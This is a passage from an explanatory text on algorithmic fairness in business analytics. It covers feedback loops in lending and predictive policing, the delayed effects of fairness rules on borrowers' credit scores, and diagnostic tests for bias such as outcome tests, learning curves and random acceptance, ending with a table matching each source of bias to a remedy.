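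Suppose that 10% of A's borrowers and 15% of B's would default at the lowest interest rate the lender offers. The lender charges higher interest when it predicts more defaults, and each percentage point of predicted default adds half a point to the real default rate. It starts by predicting 10% for A and 15% for B.

| | Predicted, A | Actual, A | Predicted, B | Actual, B | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
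| First model | 10% | 15% | 15% | 22.5% | 7.5 points |
| Second model | 15% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 26.3% | 8.8 points |
| Stable model | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% | 10 points |

If each point of predicted risk adds k points of real risk, a gap of 5 points grows to 5/(1 − k), here 10. The stable model is perfectly calibrated, so an audit comparing its predictions with later defaults would reveal no error, even though the lender's own prices cause half of the gap. If k were 1 or more, predictions would keep rising and never settle.

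Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a stable model if the data change only a little when the model does, and if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upwards in every direction like a bowl). If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of methods that update a model continually, as many recommendation systems do.

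A stable model is not necessarily a good one. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, a coin's bias depends partly on the prediction, and the model with the smallest performative risk makes more extreme predictions than the stable one. These predictions make the outcomes more certain and so easier to predict. A lender that minimised its prediction error this way could have a reason to drive risky borrowers into default. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases in which retraining settles on the model with the largest performative risk.

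Much of this work does not distinguish between groups of people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, warns that some methods for reaching stability may favour models with less varied data, which could increase bias. It describes a version of retraining that protects underrepresented groups by preparing the model for less favourable mixes of people than the one in the data.

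### Loans that leave borrowers worse off

A lender can also harm people by approving their loans, because a default damages the borrower's credit record. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether common fairness rules help the group they are meant to protect once this effect is included.

In their simulations, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repaying and falls by 150 after defaulting, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan profits on average only if that chance is above 80%, so the borrowers it chooses to accept can all expect their scores to rise.

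At the invented lender, 90% of applicants in the upper class and 40% of those in the lower class would repay. An upper-class borrower gains 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 150 = 52.5 points on average, and a lower-class borrower loses 60. Group B has 400 applicants in the upper class and 600 in the lower.

| Rule | Accepted in B | Average change in score across all of B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only the upper class | 400 | +21 |
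| Match A's selection rate of 80% | 800 | −3 |
| Accept the same share of repayers as in A, 90% | 850 | −6 |

Under both fairness rules, more people in group B who would repay get loans, but the group's average score falls because most of the extra borrowers default.

The lender could instead comply by accepting fewer people from A. An extra loan to someone in B's lower class costs the lender four times as much as refusing someone in A's upper class. If the groups were the same size, the lender would equalize the selection rates by turning away 400 people from A, and B would get no additional loans. It would expand lending to B only if B made up less than a fifth of all applicants.

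Liu and colleagues proved general versions of these points:

- If the lender needs a higher chance of repayment than the borrower does, as here, lending purely for profit never lowers a group's average score.
- Equal selection rates and equal opportunity can each raise the disadvantaged group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.
- Suppose that lending to the disadvantaged group at the other group's rate would lower its average score. Then equal selection rates will do harm if the group is a small enough part of the population. Equal opportunity can do harm in a similar way.
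- Neither rule is always better for the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity can even lead to fewer loans for that group than lending for profit, which equal selection rates never do if the group had the lower rate to begin with.

The first result depends on the lender's interests partly matching the borrower's. A firm that makes money from late fees or seizing cars may profit from loans that leave its customers worse off.

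"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" applied a lending model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and lending for profit both raised it by similar amounts. When a default cost ten times as much, the lender was so cautious that neither fairness rule did harm. The scores and repayment rates were real, but the researchers chose how much a score would change after a loan, with a gain of 75 points for repayment and a loss of 150 for default. They also followed only one round of loans and assumed that being refused doesn't hurt an applicant's score.

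That last assumption and the assumption that the lender knows each group's true repayment rates both favour the cautious lender. If the lender underestimates B's repayment rates, it lends B too little, and a rule that makes it lend more is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also suggest a different rule, in which the lender gives up a fixed amount of profit to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible. The lender would then lend to people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying, who would benefit but whom it would otherwise refuse. This rule requires a good estimate of how a loan affects borrowers.

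### When a loop reduces a bias

Retraining can also correct errors. In Pagan and colleagues' simulated platform, the recorded interest of one group was initially 0.2 too low on a scale from 0 to 1. The platform kept updating each user's recorded interest based on their clicks, and by 50,000 steps the error had disappeared. This was a feature loop, the same kind that can lower the recorded creditworthiness of people who never get a loan.

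In a test of the model loop, the platform began with a useless model and learned only from users to whom it recommended the item. The model quickly became accurate for the group with more interest in the item. It stayed inaccurate much longer for the other group, and improved only because random errors in the records occasionally led the platform to recommend the item to some of them.

A loop therefore tends to correct an error if the firm's decisions keep producing accurate data on the people it has misjudged. A lender that overrates B's applicants will accept them, see the defaults and lower its estimate. A lender that refuses them all, as with the restaurant cooks in the earlier example, gets no new loans to learn from. Likewise, a 99% stocking target did far less damage than a 70% one because a well-stocked branch usually sees all its demand. But accurate records are not enough if the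 decision changes the outcome. In the interest rate example, the lender recorded every default correctly and the gap still doubled.

### Evidence from real firms and cities

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. The studies that use real data also rely on assumptions about how decisions shape later data.

| Study | Real data | Simulated or assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Ensign and colleagues | Oakland's crime records | Where officers went and what they found |
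| Pedregal and colleagues | Daily retail sales | Stock levels and shortages |
| Liu and colleagues | Credit scores and repayment | How a loan changes a score |
| Pagan and colleagues | None | The whole platform |

None of these studies followed a real firm's model through several rounds of retraining to see whether a gap between groups grew. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites a 2021 investigation which found that real predictions from PredPol, a predictive policing program, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A feedback loop could have caused this, but so could training the program once on records that were already uneven.

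KFF Health News' *Postcard From Boston* describes a supermarket chain that decides what to stock based on how fast products sell, customer feedback and market data. The article says that such commercial decisions make it harder for people in low-income areas to eat well, but it doesn't measure how much demand the sales figures miss.

In *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, Zhao and Luo (2026) found that the richest fifth of Manhattan's neighbourhoods had 22.8 shared-bike stations per 10,000 residents, while the poorest fifth had 6.3. They argue that having fewer stations leads to fewer recorded rides, so models predict low demand and planners build elsewhere. They measured the unequal coverage but not this feedback loop. Some of the difference may also reflect commuters and visitors in the business districts, whom a count per resident leaves out.

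Hidden demand at existing stations may not distort planning much. *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (2025) estimated how many riders in New York found no bike at stations that ran out. The share of demand hidden this way was similar at large and small stations, so correcting for it would raise demand figures without greatly changing which stations look busiest. In the evening, shortages were most common around shops and offices. The study did not compare rich and poor areas, and a method based on existing stations can't estimate demand where there are no stations.

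In Washington, DC, people with low incomes could join the bike-sharing scheme for $5 a year, a much larger discount than scooter companies offered. According to *Spatial Equity of Micromobility Systems* (2022), demand for bikes, relative to supply, was higher in low-income areas than in high-income ones, but this was not true of scooters. The researchers think the discounts probably explain the difference, though they did not test this experimentally. If they are right, a model trained on scooter trips would underestimate interest in scooters in low-income areas, because price reduces the number of trips people take there.

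Zhao and Luo propose penalising differences in predicted demand between richer and poorer areas when fitting the model, and adding a bonus for poorer areas when ranking sites for new stations. This raises the forecasts for those areas by design, so it can't show whether people there would use the bikes, whereas opening some stations would. A rule in Providence, Rhode Island, has a similar effect. It requires each operator of shared bikes or scooters to have at least 5% of its trips in each of five regions of the city, according to *Estimating Censored Spatial-Temporal Demand with Applications to Shared Micromobility* (2023). The rule is meant to ensure consistent service, but it also keeps operators collecting data in areas that a demand forecast might have led them to abandon.

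## Telling the sources apart in a working system

Low scooter use in a poor neighbourhood might reflect the price, a shortage of scooters or a lack of interest, and a discount helps only if the price is the reason. Any disparity in a business analytics model can likewise have several possible sources, and the right fix depends on which one is responsible. Analysts usually see the disparity first and have to work back to its source. They have several tests for this, but each misses some sources.

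### Comparing like with like

Most analysts begin by measuring a model's performance separately for each group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that a gap between groups is weak evidence of a fault, because even the best possible model, fitted to accurate and representative data, will usually perform differently in groups that differ in their inputs or outcomes.

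They also suggest comparing the groups after weighting them to have the same mix of inputs. At the first invented lender, the equal opportunity gap was 30 points, with 800 of A's applicants and 400 of B's in the upper class. Suppose the analyst counts each upper-class applicant in B twice and each lower-class applicant as a third of a person. B then has A's mix of 800 and 200, and the lender accepts 720 of B's 800 repayers, or 90%, the same share as in A, so the whole gap comes from the mix of files. If a gap had remained, applicants with the same file would have repaid at different rates in the two groups, as those who had changed jobs did.

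Weighting can't show why B has more files in the lower class or whether those files are accurate, so it can't distinguish the lender whose borrowers in B are paid less from the one whose records are false.

Missing outcomes cause a similar difficulty if past decisions reflected something about the outcome that isn't in the files. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model can then look accurate for each group in the records but be wrong about new applicants, and that the analyst can't detect this without assuming something about how the firm chose its cases.

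### Injecting a known bias

Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the bias themselves. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) did this in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, using seven datasets popular in fairness research. Five contain tabular data on incomes, reoffending, crime, employment and German bank loans, and two contain medical images. The researchers altered only the training and tuning data, then tested the models on an untouched random sample, repeating each experiment ten times.

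One experiment removed members of the disadvantaged group. Another mislabelled some of the group's positive cases, such as women with high incomes, as negative. The table shows the average equal opportunity gap for a logistic regression, or for a neural network on image data.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Proxy strength | Unaltered data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives mislabelled | All positives mislabelled |
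|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Income, unmarried or divorced | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Crime, non-white | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Income, women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German loans, aged 25 or under | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
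| Reoffending, Black defendants | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Employment, non-white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing 80% of the group hardly changed the gap in any dataset. But mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women raised the gap in the income data from 0.08 to 0.21, as much as leaving women out of the training data altogether.

A model can probably do without most of the women's records because much of what it learns from men also applies to women. The income dataset is also large, so well over a thousand women remained after the cut. A lender with only 50 past loans to cooks has far fewer records to work with. The result is also less certain for some datasets. In the German loan data, the gap in the unaltered version varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect.

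Ceccon and colleagues measured proxy strength by training a second model to predict each person's group from the other inputs and calculating its AUC, which is 1 when the inputs identify the group perfectly. Mislabelling all the positives produced the largest gaps in the four rows with a proxy strength above 0.9, and no statistically significant change in the two rows below 0.7. When the researchers deleted the strongest proxies one at a time, label errors had less and less effect. The reason is the same as at the invented lender, where staff recorded a fifth of B's repayers as defaulters, but this lowered B's scores to 64% only if the inputs revealed who belonged to B.

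Adding data can therefore do harm. If that lender trains its model only on A's records, the model scores everyone at 80% and the lender accepts both groups. If the lender adds B's mislabelled records, and the inputs reveal the group, it refuses everyone in B. With a fifth of positives mislabelled, Ceccon and colleagues found a smaller gap in six of the eight rows when they left the disadvantaged group out of training. Most of these differences were smaller than the variation between runs, so the results suggest that including the group didn't help, but are weaker evidence that excluding it did. They recommend using scarce, high-quality data about disadvantaged groups for testing first, but warn against treating the results as a reason to neglect inclusion.

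A firm doesn't have an untouched version of its data, so Ceccon and colleagues also propose measures it can calculate from the data it has. One is proxy strength, and another, for label errors, is how much better a model separates positives from negatives in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one. This gap generally widened as they mislabelled more cases, although it hardly changed on the reoffending data. However, sparse records for the disadvantaged group would also widen it. The researchers acknowledge that it may be impossible to distinguish distorted data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

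Their findings may not carry over to a firm's own data. Real label errors may not fall at random on a group's positive cases, as the artificial ones did. The income data come from the 1994 US census. The researchers also used the original labels for testing and assumed they were correct, so the test data on reoffending would contain any racial bias in arrests.

### More rows, more inputs or a different model

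If the labels are sound, an analyst can ask why a model makes larger errors for one group. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the average error in each group into three parts:

average error = noise + bias + variance

- **Noise** is the error that would remain with the best possible prediction from the available inputs.
- **Bias**, in the statistical sense, is the error that arises because this type of model can't match the best prediction, even on average over many training samples.
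- **Variance** is the error that comes from the accident of which records were in the training data.

The gap between groups is the sum of the differences in the three parts. Each of the three earlier examples shows one part. The figures are average squared errors, so predicting a 0.8 chance of repayment for someone who repays gives a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04.

| Example | Noise (A / B) | Bias (A / B) | Variance (A / B) | What would narrow the gap |
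|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 loans to clerks, mostly in A, and 50 to cooks, mostly in B | 0.160 / 0.160 | 0 / 0 | 0.00003 / 0.003 | More loans to cooks |
| One model for people who changed jobs | 0.150 / 0.150 | 0.0004 / 0.032 | Almost 0 | A model that fits both patterns |
| Long files in A, thin files in B | 0.138 / 0.158 | 0 / 0 | Almost 0 | More information about each applicant in B |

Whether an error counts as bias or noise depends on which inputs the model is allowed to use. If the lender is not allowed to use group membership, the extra error for the job changers counts as noise, and only another input can reduce it.

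To estimate variance, an analyst refits the model on random resamples of the data and measures how much its predictions change. To find out whether more rows would help, Chen and colleagues train the model on larger and larger samples and fit a learning curve to each group's error:

error = αn^(−β) + δ

Here n is the number of records, and δ is the level at which the error would settle with unlimited data. More records will close the gap if the two groups' curves settle at the same level, but if they settle at different levels, the cause is bias or noise. Comparing two types of model on the same data helps to separate bias from noise, because the noise is the same for both models and cancels out. Noise is hard to estimate. On the income data, one method put it at 10–19% of predictions for men and 4–7% for women, while another gave overlapping ranges for the two groups.

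Chen and colleagues found that training their model on 10,000 records instead of 1,000 cut its equal opportunity gap, the difference between men and women in the share of high earners it missed, by 40%. They estimated that the gap would level off at about 0.04 with more data. Ceccon and colleagues used a version of the same dataset and found that removing most of the women made little difference. The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues enlarged the whole sample, while Ceccon and colleagues kept all the men.

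Chen and colleagues also looked for groups in which the gap was unusually large. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women but only 16% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. The inputs may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories might help. In hospital records, error rates among cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. For predicted book ratings, by contrast, the researchers concluded that collecting more reviews of books by the less represented gender might eliminate the gap.

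If noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their errors only by using more information or by making worse predictions for someone. A firm that forces the error rates to match may be making its predictions for one group worse. The firm may even have caused the noise on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that scoring people on their neighbourhood alone can be a deliberate way to limit credit to minority applicants.

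Splitting a model's error into noise, bias and variance doesn't detect label errors or a poor proxy target, because the error is measured against the recorded outcome. A model that reproduces the collections department's false defaults may be low on all three.

### Outcome tests and the marginal applicant

An outside investigator often has access only to a model's decisions and their results. The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which compares how those decisions turned out for each group. If a lender holds group B to a higher standard, the members of B who get loans should repay more often than borrowers from group A. Comparing acceptance rates is unreliable because the groups may differ in creditworthiness, and adjusting for every input can hide discrimination. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) points out that if a lender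 refuses whole neighbourhoods to exclude minority borrowers, an analysis that controls for neighbourhood would find no racial discrimination.

The outcome test can also mislead, because a lender's standard determines who only just qualifies, while the data show how all accepted borrowers did on average. In the thin-file example, the lender used an 80% cut-off for everyone, and accepted borrowers repaid 95% of the time in A and 85% in B. An investigator would wrongly conclude that the lender had been stricter with A. Researchers call this infra-marginality.

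Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, show that the same search and success rates can result from discrimination against either of two groups. In their example, police search 71% of "red" drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, and search 64% of "blue" drivers and find it in 44%. Officers might be discriminating against red drivers, searching them when they see at least a 30% chance of guilt but searching blue drivers only at 35%. But if guilt is easier to judge among blue drivers, the same figures would result from officers discriminating against blue drivers, searching them at 25% and red drivers at 30%.

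Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, propose a stricter rule, under which an investigator concludes that a lender discriminated against a group only if that group had both a lower acceptance rate and a higher repayment rate among those accepted. They proved that this conclusion is correct as long as the group's share of applicants rises or falls steadily with the chance of repayment. They found this condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police searches.

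It can fail when one group is easier to judge, as in the thin-file example. With a 70% cut-off, that lender accepts 50% of group A, and those borrowers repay 95% of the time. It accepts everyone in group B, who repay 80% of the time. Because A has the lower acceptance rate and the higher repayment rate, the stricter rule would also wrongly indicate discrimination against A. An investigator should check whether the files are equally informative before relying on either test.

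Firms that assign applicants to loan officers at random can directly estimate how often marginal applicants repay. In the earlier example of two loan officers, the more lenient one made 20 more loans per 100 applicants from B and got about 14 more repayments, so the marginal applicants repaid about 72% of the time. If the marginal applicants in A repaid only 60% of the time, the lender would be turning away applicants in B who were more likely to repay than some it accepted in A.

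Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, used this approach at a British high-cost lender that assigned new applicants to examiners in rotation. Marginal immigrant applicants brought in £570 more long-run profit than marginal native-born applicants, and marginal older applicants £347 more than younger ones. There was no difference between men and women. When the researchers repeated the test with short-run default, the measure the lender used to assess its examiners, they found no bias against immigrants or older people. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than others who were just as profitable in the long run, and examiners had a reason to avoid early defaults.

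The bias therefore came mainly from a poor target rather than from prejudice, so training examiners to avoid prejudice would not have addressed its main cause. Dobbie and colleagues estimated that choosing marginal applicants by predicted long-run profit would have removed the bias and raised profit per applicant by about 61%.

Even a marginal test assumes that the decision-maker is pursuing the outcome the investigator measures. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, show that outcome tests are logically invalid in a more flexible model that links outcomes and decisions more loosely. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* defends a narrower use of marginal tests, which can still show that someone is not ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome they are supposed to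 consider.

An employer can test a tool that ranks candidates by comparing people in neighbouring positions. If candidates from group B regularly outperform the group A candidates ranked just above them, the ranking underrates group B. According to *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021), infra-marginality should matter less in long lists, where neighbouring candidates are nearly equal, although the test can still miss a small bias.

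### Ruling out explanations at an online lender

For lenders that set individual interest rates, the test can be based on profit. A lender that prices risk accurately should earn similar returns from every group. *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* (Coots, Nyarko and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The platform's prices therefore favoured Black borrowers and men, relative to their risk.

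Coots and colleagues then tested three explanations:

- **Risk aversion.** The platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans. But Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, so this should have made their loans more profitable.
- **Shopping around.** Black applicants and men might have been quicker to reject expensive offers. The gaps remained when the researchers estimated returns as if every approved applicant had accepted the first offer.
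- **Miscalibration.** The platform kept its risk score secret, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs. It underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and overestimated women's. The platform's actual interest rates showed the same pattern. At a given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

This fits the miscalibration Bakker and colleagues found in credit scores. Adding race and gender to the inputs corrected the model, but it would also have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. Using these traits in lending is disparate treatment. Finding the source of a bias doesn't guarantee that the fix will be legal or will help the group the investigator was worried about.

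The profit test relies on money received, so a collections department's labels don't affect it. But a lender that refused a random half of B's applicants and treated the rest fairly would still pass the test. The platform had also inferred race from surnames and locations, which may blur differences between groups, as postal codes do.

### Second measures and random acceptance

When outcome tests and error splits miss an error, it is usually in the records themselves. To find it, an analyst needs a second measure whose errors have a different cause. Comparing costs with illness exposed the flaw in the care-management tool, and comparing early defaults with long-run profit exposed the flaw at the British lender. Bank statements would expose the hypothetical lender's false defaults.

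A lender has no outcomes to check for applicants it refused. The cleanest solution is to accept a few at random, as Monedo did. Kozodoi and colleagues found that tests on previously accepted customers typically misjudged a model's AUC by 0.12, compared with its AUC on that random sample.

If the invented lender accepted 100 refused applicants from each group, it would learn their repayment rates to within about ten percentage points. If 60% of B's repaid and only 40% of A's, the score would be underrating B. But if the true rate were 40% in both groups, as in the original figures, each 100 loans would lose $52,000 at the earlier gain of $200 per repaid loan and loss of $1,000 per default. Accepting only people just below the 83.3% cut-off would lose much less, at $4,000 per 100 loans if they had an 80% chance of repaying. This would show whether the cut-off is equally strict for both groups,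 but it would provide no information about people with much lower scores.

Random acceptance, like exploration in hiring, doesn't reveal errors in what the staff record afterwards, and it can't include people who never applied.

### Matching the remedy to the source

| Source | Tell-tale sign | Test | Remedy that fits | Remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy target | People with equal scores differ on the real goal | Compare the target with a second measure | Change the target | A more accurate model of the same target |
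| Label errors | B's recorded outcomes are worse than its real ones | Recheck a sample against an independent source | Correct the labels | More records with the same errors |
| Selective labels | The model does much better on past accepted cases than on new ones | Accept some cases at random, or compare strict and lenient staff | Use the new outcomes in training and testing | Counting every refusal as a failure |
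| Too few records | B's error keeps falling as the sample grows | Draw a learning curve for each group | Collect more records from B | Forcing error rates to match |
| One model for two patterns | A gap remains after weighting the groups to have the same inputs | Compare with a model that allows different patterns | Add an input that explains the difference | Giving B's records more weight |
| Thin files | B's error stays higher with more records and with other models | Add inputs for a trial sample | Collect more informative inputs | More records with the same inputs |
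| Proxy variable | An input predicts less once the model includes the group | Add the group to a test version | Estimate the weights with the group, then score everyone as if they had the same group value, if the law allows | Deleting one obvious proxy |
| Accurate data about an unequal world | Independent checks confirm the records, and the gap remains | No single test; rule out the other sources | Change the product or policy, such as offering smaller payments | Rewriting accurate labels |
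| Decision rule or overrides | The scores are accurate, but the gap grows when the firm acts on them | Measure the gap before and after each decision step | Change the cut-off, objective or override policy | Retraining the model |
| Feedback loop | Records increase wherever the firm looks or lends | Check a random sample of cases in every round | Correct for each case's chance of selection | Retraining more often on the same records |
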